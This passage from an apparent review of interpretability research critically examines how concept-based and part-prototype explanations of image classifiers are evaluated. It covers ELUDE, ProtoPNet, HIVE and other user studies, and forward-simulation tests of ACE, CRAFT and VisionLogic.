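This is a good reason not to list the speckle as an ordinary reason for the prediction, but it does not justify letting readers believe that the remaining concepts fully explain the prediction. Choosing methods by their results in user studies could make the omissions worse. Nauta and colleagues cite critics who argue that such studies favour simple, expected explanations over ones that describe the network more accurately.

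A compromise is to explain what one can and report how much is left. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, do this with a sum of two parts, which they fit to reproduce the class that a network predicts for each picture:

$$W_A^{\top}A(x)+V^{\top}Uf(x).$$

$A(x)$ lists which labelled attributes, such as "tree" or "floor", are present in a picture, and $W_A$ contains their weights for each class. $f(x)$ contains the network's activations, which $U$ reduces to a few unlabelled features with weights $V$. Ramaswamy and colleagues fit the attribute weights first and use the activations only to explain what the attributes don't. If they fitted both parts together, the activations could account for everything, including what the attributes can explain.

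They tested this on a network that recognises scenes, using 112 attributes. When the network only had to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes, six attributes reproduced 95.7% of its predictions. A linear model with access to all the activations reproduced 97.7%, which they treat as the upper limit for this set of pictures. With 16 scene categories, the attributes reproduced only 46.2%, against a limit of 78.0%. So about 32 predictions in 100 depended on information in the activations but not in the attributes. Eight unlabelled features were enough to complete the explanation.

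Even the 46.2% figure makes the explanation look better than it is. The attributes reproduced 99% of the "home or hotel" predictions but only 14% of those for "workplace", and none for seven of the 16 categories. The attribute model probably fell back on "home or hotel", a common category, when it lacked better evidence. Studies should therefore report the unexplained share for each class as well as overall.

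People can understand some of the remainder. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the pictures that most activated the unlabelled features and recognised bowling alleys and castle-like buildings, which had no label in the dataset. For the zebra classifier, an explanation could show that stripes and animal parts reproduce 70% of the predictions and that adding the unnamed speckle raises this to 90%. Readers would then know that something is missing and could look at the patches themselves.

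### Competing uses of "coherence"

Researchers use "coherence" and "coherency" for different things, which makes much of this debate hard to follow. In ACE's explanation of "basketball", the patches of players' jerseys look alike, so the concept can be coherent in Ghorbani and colleagues' sense. In the Co-12 list, coherence means agreement with people's knowledge and beliefs. Someone who expects the network to rely on the ball will find the jerseys implausible, so the explanation does badly on Co-12 coherence even if it correctly describes the network.

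Nauta and colleagues therefore insist on judging coherence separately from correctness. Yet 73 of the papers that introduced an explanation method measured only one Co-12 property, often coherence. Judged by coherence alone, an explanation that replaced the jerseys with the ball would look better while being less correct.

Researchers also disagree about whether coherence can be judged without user studies. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, left it out of their automated benchmark for prototypes because they think it requires such studies. Nauta and colleagues list automated tests that compare an explanation with the one that domain knowledge would suggest, but Nauta and Seifert warn that scores from such tests correlate poorly with how people behave in studies.

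*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) uses "coherency" for a property of importance scores. For each concept $i$, they calculate $\eta_i$, the average similarity between the network's activations for a segment and for the picture it came from. Coherency is the correlation between $\eta_i$ and the concept's importance score across the highest-scoring concepts. If three concepts have importance scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, coherency is 1, even if the segments within each concept look nothing like each other. The paper also uses "coherency" for a mathematical property of Shapley values.

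For Akpudo and colleagues, coherence measures how consistently the predictions rebuilt from the concepts, $\hat f$, follow the network's own predictions, $f$. They borrow a formula from signal processing:

$$\gamma^2=\frac{|G_{f\hat f}|^2}{G_{ff}\,G_{\hat f\hat f}},$$

where $G_{f\hat f}$ describes how the two series vary together at a given frequency, and the other terms describe how each varies by itself. Because the formula squares the joint term, it ignores the sign. If every rebuilt prediction were the exact negative of the network's, $\hat f=-f$, the coherence would still be 1. Akpudo and colleagues average it with a separate measure of accuracy to get what they call a Faith score.

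Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "coherent" in yet another sense, to mean stable. Because the term has several meanings, similar scores can measure different things. ACE scored 99% in the intruder test and 98.8% on Akpudo and colleagues' coherence measure for a picture of an Australian kelpie, but only the first score depends on whether people find the patches alike.

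## Human studies of prototype explanations

ACE explains a class with groups of image patches, whereas a part-prototype network explains a single prediction by pairing each prototype with a region of the new image. Readers of the network's explanation therefore have to recognise the prototype and also judge whether the region looks like it.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, on which many later part-prototype networks build. They trained it to recognise 200 species of birds, with ten prototypes per species. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and produce a list of activations $z$ for each cell. A prototype $p_j$ is a list of the same length. The network then takes three steps:

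1. For each prototype, it finds the cell with the closest activations. It converts the squared distance $d^2=\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$ into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant.
2. It multiplies each similarity score by a weight for each species.
3. It adds up the results for each species and turns the sums into probabilities.

In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A prototype starts training with a weight of 1 for its own species and $-0.5$ for the others, and the last stage of training adjusts these weights. With the initial weights, the two prototypes alone would give the clay-coloured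 sparrow a score of $3.954-0.5\times1.447\approx3.23$ and Brewer's sparrow a score of $1.447-0.5\times3.954\approx-0.53$.

Training also moves each prototype onto the activations of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Each prototype therefore corresponds to a real picture, which the explanation shows next to the region the prototype matched.

Since the prediction is a sum, researchers can calculate each prototype's contribution without asking anyone. The user studies below therefore leave out importance and test whether people understand the prototypes, the matches or the decision. The new element is the match between a prototype and a new picture. Someone might recognise a beak in the prototype and a belly in the new picture but see no resemblance between them. One half of coherency is that examples look alike, and the match in effect extends this to a picture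 the network has never seen. Explicitness also depends on the match, because a reader who sees no resemblance cannot follow the explanation.

### How a match can mislead

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people can interpret ProtoPNet's reasoning only if the network's measure of similarity between patches matches human judgment. They showed that the network can rate patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look similar.

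To find patches that only the network treats as similar, they started with photographs that it classified correctly and matched sensibly, such as one where a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then searched for a way to move the match elsewhere by changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. In one case, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than before. People could not see the changes, and the network still classified all the altered photographs correctly.

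To show the opposite failure, they saved the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when pictures come from different sources. The network found strong and plausible matches in compressed test pictures of these species, but the similarity scores dropped sharply when the researchers used the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people. The network had apparently learned to use the compression marks as evidence for these species, though its explanations showed only parts of birds.

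The compression result is more troubling because it occurs without an attack on the network. People could all agree that the prototype shows a head and resembles the head in the new picture, and still be wrong about what the network detected. Hoffmann and colleagues judged the resemblances themselves and illustrated them with examples from three networks, so their experiments do not measure how often people's judgments differ from the network's matches. They describe the work as a call for caution. They also found that training on altered pictures made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy.

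### HIVE: can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first user studies of ProtoPNet in *HIVE*. (This is not the Kim who developed TCAV.) They recruited 950 people on Mechanical Turk for 19 studies of 50 people each and compared ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, GradCAM and BagNet. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one of them is present in the picture. GradCAM and BagNet produce heat maps. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they knew about birds.

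In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The table shows the results for birds, and its last column covers only pictures that the model had classified correctly.

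| Method | Correct predictions people believed | Wrong predictions people believed | Chose the correct prediction out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

On average, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. However, no group judged predictions without explanations. People who know little about birds might believe most predictions anyway, so the 60% does not show that the explanations increased their trust. The difference between the first two columns better shows how much the explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It was 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet, the largest of the four, and only 3 for ProtoTree.

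HIVE summarizes accuracy in the distinction task as only about 40%, but individual results ranged from 26% to 71%. When the model misclassified a bird, participants chose the correct prediction only 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet. HIVE reports no such results for the two prototype networks.

ProtoTree's low score is more likely due to its prototypes and their matches than to its tree structure. In pilot studies, people found its sequences of up to ten steps overwhelming, so participants in the main study made only the last two decisions themselves. They also answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly.

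Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching region. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's own similarity scores was 0.06, so the two were practically unrelated. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were $-0.25$ ($p=0.49$) in the distinction task and $-0.52$ ($p=0.12$) in the agreement task. Because neither was significantly negative, Kim and colleagues conclude that the network's measure of similarity differs from people's.

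The evidence about ProtoPNet is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A negative correlation apparently counts as agreement here, presumably because the most similar prototype has rank 1. The p-values are what one would expect from ten data points, perhaps one for each prototype in an explanation. With so few points, even a correlation of $-0.6$ would not be significant, so the $-0.52$ might reflect a fair amount of agreement.

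HIVE mainly measures explicitness, since both tasks test whether people draw the right conclusion from the whole explanation. It is a weaker measure of whether explanations are immediate. The ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average and the GradCAM studies 6.9, but people spent some of the extra time rating similarity. HIVE does not measure meaningfulness, because nobody had to say what a prototype showed. It also does not measure the coherency of a prototype's examples, because each prototype had only one example.

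People viewed the explanations more favorably than their results would suggest. They rated their understanding between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after seeing how they had done. On average, they would still choose a model with explanations unless one without them was at least 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9% for high-risk ones.

### Testing the prototype, the match and the decision separately

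*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) raises several objections to HIVE. It tested only two part-prototype networks on one dataset, and it relied on fine-grained ratings, which people may interpret differently. It assumed that the prototypes made sense. It showed each prototype as a rectangle, which can cover much more than the region that activated it. It also grouped the prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, although the network combines the scores of all its prototypes.

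Their own study divides the explanation into three parts and tests each separately. They trained six part-prototype networks and applied ACE to three datasets: birds, cars, and seven groups of cats and dogs and their wild relatives. They outlined the most active area instead of using rectangles. Participants on Mechanical Turk had to pass a qualification test first.

To judge the prototypes, participants compared 1,104 pairs of patches from different methods and chose the better one in each pair. In a second version, with 1,304 new pairs, they could also answer "both" or "none". The tests of the match had the same two versions, with 1,156 and 1,984 comparisons, but each option was a prototype together with the region it matched. ACE does not match prototypes to new pictures, so for ACE the researchers paired two patches from the same concept. In the test of the decision, participants saw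 an explanation and guessed which class the network had chosen, for 607 explanations in all.

| Method | Prototype preferred | Prototype acceptable | Match preferred | Match acceptable | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 51.7% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.0% | 60.3% | 46.1% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 38.7% | 51.8% | 43.9% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
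| ProtoTree | 63.6% | 89.6% | 51.9% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 73.3% | 95.2% | 71.9% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 47.4% | 61.1% | 48.3% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ACE | 37.6% | 53.3% | 22.6% | 30.6% | not tested |

TesNet is the clearest example of why matches should be tested separately from prototypes. People accepted 95% of its prototypes but only 43% of its matches, and no method did better on matches.

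Davoodi and colleagues explain that these networks only need to tell classes apart. If a region is 5 away from the right prototype and at least 6 away from all the others, the network can choose the right class even though the region looks nothing like the prototype. In one experiment, TesNet had only one prototype for each of the seven animal groups and was still about 88% accurate, but the matches looked very poor.

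The test of the prototypes comes closest to measuring meaningfulness, but it also partly measures what the Co-12 list calls coherence, which is agreement with what people expect. Its instructions said that a good patch had to contain "relevant and identifying regions" of the animal or car and nothing more. A patch of water behind a duck would fail, although people would recognise it and the network might well rely on it. The test also does not check whether different people give a prototype the same meaning.

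The match test measures likeness, the first half of coherency, but not whether prototypes differ from each other. People accepted only 31% of ACE's pairs from the same concept, whereas participants in ACE's original study found the intruder 99% of the time. Both results can be true, because five patches can vary a good deal and still have more in common with each other than with an intruder. Davoodi and colleagues also used a different network and pictures.

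The results of the two versions of the match test are not very consistent. When people had to choose between ProtoPNet and ACE, they preferred ProtoPNet's match 87% of the time. When they could also answer "both" or "none", they accepted 31% of ProtoPNet's matches and 29% of ACE's in the same kind of comparison. The low overall acceptance rate is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the methods.

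The high scores in the decision test are little evidence that people understood the pictures. Participants saw the ten most active prototypes in order, each with a relative confidence and its class number. The instructions explained that the network chooses a class by how similar and how frequent its prototypes are. If seven of the ten prototypes belonged to class 14, people could answer "14" without looking at the pictures. In HIVE, which hid the scores, people chose the right class from ProtoPNet's explanations only 54.5% of the time. Davoodi and colleagues are right that hiding the scores leaves out part of how the network decides, but showing them lets people answer without judging the matches. The test measures whether the final sum is explicit, but not whether people can follow the matches that go into it.

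The researchers also used only pictures for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool, this was true of only 12% of bird pictures, and even its top 100 prototypes, out of 202, reproduced just 39% of its decisions. Most of its predictions therefore have no short explanation of this kind. For the pictures that remained, each prototype came with three possible classes, which probably explains why people guessed so badly.

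### One picture or several?

A single patch often doesn't show which of its features matters. If a prototype shows a blue wing, the network might be matching the colour or the shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much characteristics such as colour, shape and texture matter to each prototype. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several patches instead. In their method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in activation space rather than a point. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity score, so any training patch in it can represent the prototype.

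For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single picture suggested that the red throat mattered. ProtoConcepts showed several pictures, including some of birds with grey throats, and Ma and colleagues concluded that the prototype represented a broader feature, the grey head and its transition to the body.

In a user study comparing ProtoConcepts with ProtoPNet, participants saw explanations for the two classes that the network considered most likely and chose the one they thought it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, a statistically significant difference ($p=0.003$). Guessing would give 50%. ProtoConcepts shows several image patches for each prototype, but it also trains the network differently, so the extra patches may not be the only cause of the improvement. A study could isolate their effect by showing one group a single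 patch from each ProtoConcepts prototype and another group several.

People did much worse with ProtoPNet in this study than in HIVE. Assuming they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it 39% of the time in HIVE's four-way choice but only 3% of the time in this two-way choice. The network's two most likely classes are often similar species, which may make this choice harder. Accuracy figures for ProtoPNet are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which alternatives people chose from.

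Like HIVE, the study by Ma and colleagues measures explicitness. Ma and colleagues aimed to make prototypes more meaningful, but they neither asked people to name them nor tested coherency by asking whether the patches in a ball look alike.

### Useful and redundant prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022), 15 people played "Guess who?" with ten everyday ImageNet classes. They saw the prototypes for a class and guessed the class. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, whose prototypes often come from other classes. But when they judged each prototype separately, they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's completely useful for identifying the class.

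A set of prototypes can do well in the game even if most of them are useless. One of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for "snowmobile" showed the whole vehicle, which is enough to guess the class regardless of the other nine. The usefulness ratings also measure what helps a person identify a snowmobile, not importance to the network, which may rely on the snow.

Prototypes for the same class often repeat each other. The researchers counted five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, as showing its neck. Even when they trained the network on artificial pictures in which each class had its own two shapes, the two prototypes for a class looked similar. One shape was enough to identify the class, so the network could classify the pictures without learning the other.

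The 15 participants judged redundancy in the ImageNet prototypes and marked 15% of ProtoPNet's and 20.6% of ProtoTree's as non-redundant. The question was meant to test the second half of coherency, whether concepts differ, but the answers may also reflect meaningfulness. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues caution that people may have marked prototypes as non-redundant because they seemed meaningless, since a meaningless patch does not repeat anything. The study did not test whether people agreed on what a prototype meant or how quickly they understood it.

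### Splitting inconsistent prototypes

PIP-Net shows ten patches per prototype, so people can see when the patches don't belong together. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method that lets users split such prototypes. A user who finds a prototype inconsistent sorts its patches into concept A, concept B or "something else". The method then copies the part of the network that detects the prototype and trains one version to respond to A and the other to B, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

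They tested it with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between users on the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

An algorithm picked the ten most suspicious prototypes for each dataset, so the first column does not show that nine out of ten PIP-Net prototypes for birds are inconsistent. The second column probably makes the method look better than it is, because people judged splits they had just made themselves and there was no comparison with a random split. As with CRAFT's sub-concepts, smaller groups also tend to look more uniform however one divides the original group.

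The disagreement about pets raises a problem for personalised explanations. Michalski and colleagues suggest that these prototypes contained more than two concepts, so users had to choose which two to separate. Two users could then end up with different prototypes for the same original network. The study measures similarity within a prototype, and the agreement between users hints at shared meaning, though nobody named the concepts. It does not test explicitness, because nobody used the new prototypes to understand a prediction.

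### Generated prototypes

All the prototypes so far come from real pictures, which may be unavailable if the data are private. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make pictures that strongly activate one feature of a trained classifier and as little else as possible. The search starts from the name of a class that activates the feature. In one task of the user study, participants saw a set of these prototypes and a set whose search had started from random class names, and chose the set that fitted the input picture better. They chose correctly 73% of the time on ImageNet.

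Random classes make this an easy test. If the picture shows a tortoise and the random set shows trucks, people can choose correctly without knowing which feature of the tortoise the prototypes represent.

Borycki and colleagues compare ProDG's 73% with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, two methods that take prototypes from real pictures. These figures are probably not comparable. The standard deviations for ProDG and EPIC, 0.44 and 0.5, fit individual right-or-wrong answers, but InfoDisent's 0.15 is far too small for that. For birds, they also report an accuracy of 0.62 and a p-value of $3\cdot10^{-5}$ for ProtoConcepts, which match the results of Ma and colleagues' own study, where people had a different task.

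Participants also ranked the three methods by how well each explained the recognition of a picture. With 1 as the best possible rank, ProDG averaged 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20. The paper reports a significant difference between ProDG and InfoDisent but not between ProDG and EPIC, although the second gap is more than three times as large. A test with one threshold for all pairs cannot produce both results, so they may have been swapped.

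People also rated, from 1 to 5, how similar the prototypes were to the input picture and how coherent each row of prototypes looked. The study did not test whether people see the same meaning in a generated picture. Its choice tasks relate only loosely to explicitness, since people could choose by general resemblance.

### Finding the prototype in a new picture

Researchers can ask people to predict a match instead of asking whether it looks good. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) showed 120 participants prototypes from three methods and asked which of four regions in a new picture each one corresponded to. People chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, which assigns every location in a picture to exactly one concept, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM. Guessing would give 25%. Allowing for guessing, they knew the answer in about 59%, 47% and 37% of cases, respectively.

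A correct choice shows that people can apply what they saw in the prototype to a new picture in the same way as the network. HIVE's similarity ratings could not show this. The task's difficulty depends on the three wrong regions, just as an intruder test's difficulty depends on the intruder. For example, telling the upper part of a wing from the lower part is harder than telling a wing from a wheel.

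Participants also rated how consistently each prototype captured the same object part, and DisParQ scored significantly higher than both other methods. This is a narrower requirement than coherency. A prototype that responds to orange feathers anywhere on a bird could have very similar examples, but it would get a low rating if the feathers were on the breast in one picture and on the wing in the next. Pardyl and colleagues designed DisParQ to find parts, so the question suits it better than it suits a method that finds colours or textures.

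## Whether explanations help people predict a model or decide with it

Someone who can find a prototype in a new picture understands the prototype but may still not know what the network will predict. Suppose a network that tells huskies from wolves relies on two concepts, grey fur and snow, and everyone can name both correctly and pick out the patch that doesn't belong in each concept's set. Grey fur doesn't help them predict the network's output, because both animals have it, even though the network might fail without it. Snow would help only if they know that it counts towards "wolf" and roughly how much.

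*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) criticises the user tests of ACE and ICE for this reason, arguing that asking people to assign images to concepts cannot measure what they have learned about the model. Participants in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) have to do a little more, because they predict where a single feature will activate in a new image. But someone could do this perfectly for a snow feature without knowing how snow affects the model's prediction.

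Forward simulatability is how well someone who has seen explanations can predict the model's output on new inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes it from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version. In the husky example, a forward question is whether the network will call a new photograph a wolf. A counterfactual question is whether it would still say "wolf" if grass replaced the snow. (Some researchers now put these questions to language models instead of people, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes.)

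Forward simulation tests the whole explanation, so when people predict the model badly, the result does not show why. The concepts may mean nothing to them, the scores may misdescribe the model, an important concept may be missing, or the display may be confusing.

### Predicting a classifier without its explanations

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed a forward simulation test that later studies of concept explanations adopted. They recruited 1,150 people online and mainly tested saliency maps. Each participant sees only one kind of explanation and goes through these steps:

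1. **Practice.** Participants study simple images with explanations and the model's predictions, then predict its output for other images. Those who fail leave the study.
2. **Quiz.** A few questions check that they understand the goal, which is to predict the model's answer even when the model is wrong.
3. **Training.** They study five images, each with an explanation and the model's prediction.
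4. **Test.** They predict the model's output for seven new images without explanations. They can look back at the training images.
5. **Repetition.** They go through training and testing twice more, with further training images.

The test also includes an image from the training set, to catch people who are not paying attention.

Participants have to predict without explanations because an explanation can reveal the answer. If a new picture came with patches of wolf faces, people could answer "wolf" without having learned anything about the network. In HIVE's distinction task, by contrast, people could see the explanations while they chose.

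A baseline group sees the same training images and predictions but no explanations. This matters because people can learn a good deal from examples alone. A control group sees maps that highlight whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of how the model works, which shows whether any highlighting at all makes people do better. If $a_1,a_2,a_3$ are a group's average accuracies in the three sessions and $b_1,b_2,b_3$ those of the baseline group, the explanation's utility is

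$$U=\frac{a_1+a_2+a_3}{b_1+b_2+b_3}.$$

A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference on average, and a score below 1 means people did better without them.

Many people can already tell a husky from a wolf, so if the network is usually right, they can predict its answer by naming the animal, without learning how the network works. Colin and colleagues therefore chose images so that the network classified only half of them correctly. With two classes, someone who names every animal correctly then matches the network only half the time, and has to learn the network's own rule to do better.

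### ACE, CRAFT and VisionLogic

Fel and colleagues used this protocol to compare ACE with CRAFT on three tasks. The first, telling huskies from wolves, tested whether people could detect a bias in the network. The second, classifying leaves, tested whether they could learn visual cues that only experts know. The third, telling kit foxes from red foxes, tested whether they could understand the network's mistakes.

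Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison and added their own method, *VisionLogic*. VisionLogic ranks the features in the network's last layer by how much they contribute to the predicted class, and adds them up until they reproduce the prediction. It then blurs parts of the picture to find a region that a feature depends on, and draws a box around it. The leaf pictures were no longer available, so Geng and colleagues used otters and beavers instead. They analysed data from 465 people, with 18 to 45 in each group.

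The table shows the utility scores, together with the baseline groups' average accuracy over the three sessions.

| Task | Study | Accuracy without explanations | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | Fel and colleagues | 61.6% | 1.15 | 1.53 | not tested |
| Husky or wolf | Geng and colleagues | 68.2% | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Leaves | Fel and colleagues | 75.2% | 1.05 | 1.15 | not tested |
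| Otter or beaver | Geng and colleagues | 89.0% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | Fel and colleagues | 59.9% | 0.78 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Kit fox or red fox | Geng and colleagues | 85.7% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic helped most with huskies and wolves, where people who saw its explanations correctly predicted the network's output 85% of the time, significantly more often than every other group. With otters and beavers, the VisionLogic group did significantly better than people who saw ACE or CRAFT, but not significantly better than people who saw no explanations ($p=0.16$). With foxes, the groups did not differ significantly ($p=0.058$).

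On the husky and wolf task, people given CRAFT's explanations were right 94% of the time in the study by Fel and colleagues but only 61% of the time in the study by Geng and colleagues. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the second figure has a standard error of only about 3 percentage points. The display may be responsible. Fel and colleagues showed crops that typify each concept, along with maps of where the concept appears in the picture. Geng and colleagues showed every method's concepts as boxes, to keep presentation from affecting the comparison. But a box shows only where a concept is, and people may need the typical crops to work out what it is. The two studies also used different pictures. A utility score therefore depends on the display and task as well as the method. In each study, the team's own method scored highest.

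The fox results show that a method can do well in intruder tests without helping people predict the network. Fel and colleagues reported in the same paper that people found the intruder among CRAFT's crops far more often than chance. Yet CRAFT's explanations lowered people's accuracy on foxes from 60% to 52%. The intruder test had different participants and did not focus on foxes, so the fox concepts may have been less coherent than the others.

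### How much depends on the task

One objection to forward simulation is that success depends as much on the task and on what people already know as on the explanation. The fox results support this. Without explanations, people predicted the network correctly 60% of the time in one study and 86% in the other, although both studies used the same two classes. For otters and beavers, the baseline group reached 84% in the first session. Explanations had little to add, because either the network was usually right and people simply named the animal, or its rule was obvious from a few examples.

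Dividing by the baseline does not fully correct for this. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the highest possible utility was $100/89.0\approx1.12$ for otters and beavers but $100/68.2\approx1.47$ for huskies and wolves. One could instead calculate how much of the baseline group's shortfall from 100% the explanations removed. VisionLogic's explanations removed 83% of it for otters and beavers, and 54% for huskies and wolves. By this measure they helped more with otters and beavers, even though their utility was higher for huskies and wolves. Studies should therefore report the accuracies as well as the ratios.

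The objection is weaker when researchers compare groups within one task. If they assign people to groups at random, prior knowledge should be about equal in each group and cannot explain a consistent difference between them. Prior knowledge can still hide a difference if it leaves people too little room to improve. A benefit in one task also does not guarantee a benefit in another, as the fox results show.

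Researchers can also remove prior knowledge by inventing the classes. Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They trained a network that relied mainly on the legs, somewhat on the animal's colour and slightly on the shape of the blocks. Participants judged whether the legs, colour, block shape, background and posture were each relevant to the network. This task tests knowledge similar to what forward simulation tests, though it isn't forward simulation itself, since someone who doesn't know what the network relies on will struggle to predict its output.

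The analysis covered answers from 192 people. One group, who saw only pictures sorted by the network's prediction and certainty, judged 81% of the attributes correctly. Another group, who saw concepts extracted with a version of ICE's method, judged only 32% correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Only 19% of this group realised that the background was irrelevant. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so people couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or legs mattered.

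Prior knowledge cannot explain this failure, but the concepts may have been poor. Sixt and colleagues had to adapt ICE's method to an unusual network, and the five concepts that correlated most strongly with the network's output had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34. The study is good evidence that highlighting a region does not help when several attributes are in the same place, but weaker evidence against concept explanations that name the attribute.

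Measuring how well people can predict a model requires testing them, not just asking them. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) ran a study with 200 people and a system that classified the sentiment of text. Explanations changed how predictable the system seemed but not how accurately people predicted it. Making the system more random made people's predictions less accurate but did not make the system seem less predictable.

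### How many concepts a reader can use

In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants overlooked more of the concepts in a picture when they had a longer list. As they marked concepts, the interface calculated a score for each of four types of scene, and they then chose the type they thought the network had predicted. The explanation stayed on the screen, unlike in Colin and colleagues' protocol, so this task tests whether people can use an explanation, not whether they have learned from it.

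The scene that scored highest on the concepts people had marked matched the network's prediction 64.8% of the time with eight concepts, 63.2% with 16 and 63.6% with 32. Guessing would match it 25% of the time. The group that saw example pictures instead of concepts matched it 60.0% of the time. If each group had about 31 people, the 4.8-point difference between the example group and the eight-concept group has a standard error of about 7 points, so the study provides little evidence that concepts were more useful than examples.

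These figures probably overstate how well people would do with real concept explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the correct concepts would lead to the network's answer, so the explanations were never wrong. They also show that explanations of the same network depend heavily on the labelled pictures used to produce them. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection of pictures, but were a plaything and a road with another.

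Participants then chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. For each option, they saw how many of the network's predictions it explained correctly, so they had to weigh simplicity against correctness.

| Number of concepts | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 32 | 21% |
| 64 | 6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the 112 in a well-known concept bottleneck model for birds or the more than 1,000 that some other methods use. But the results don't suggest a sharp limit at 32. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and 73% of people preferred 16 or fewer.

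The results also help to separate the two parts of explicitness, immediacy and understandability. People spent longer on each picture when they had more concepts to check, so a short list clearly makes an explanation more immediate. It is less certain that a short list also makes the explanation more understandable, because people recognised more of the concepts but predicted the network about as well with a long list.

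Even 16 concepts are probably too many for a SENN, because these participants read names and did not have to interpret grids of pictures.

### Deciding with a concept bottleneck model

A doctor using a model usually wants to make the right diagnosis, not to predict what the model will say. Concept bottleneck models could help because they base their predictions on concepts that people have named. Users can check whether the model has detected the right concepts, correct any mistakes and see how the prediction changes.

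*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* tested concept explanations with 12 skin disease experts and with 104 lay people who played Blackjack with a model's advice. The explanations made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, object that neither part of the study had a group that worked without the model, so it cannot show how much the model helped. Every lay participant did play one game without the model, but it was always their first, when they had the least practice. No group of experts saw only the model's prediction, so the effect of the concepts on experts cannot be separated from that of the prediction. The lay groups had only 13 people each.

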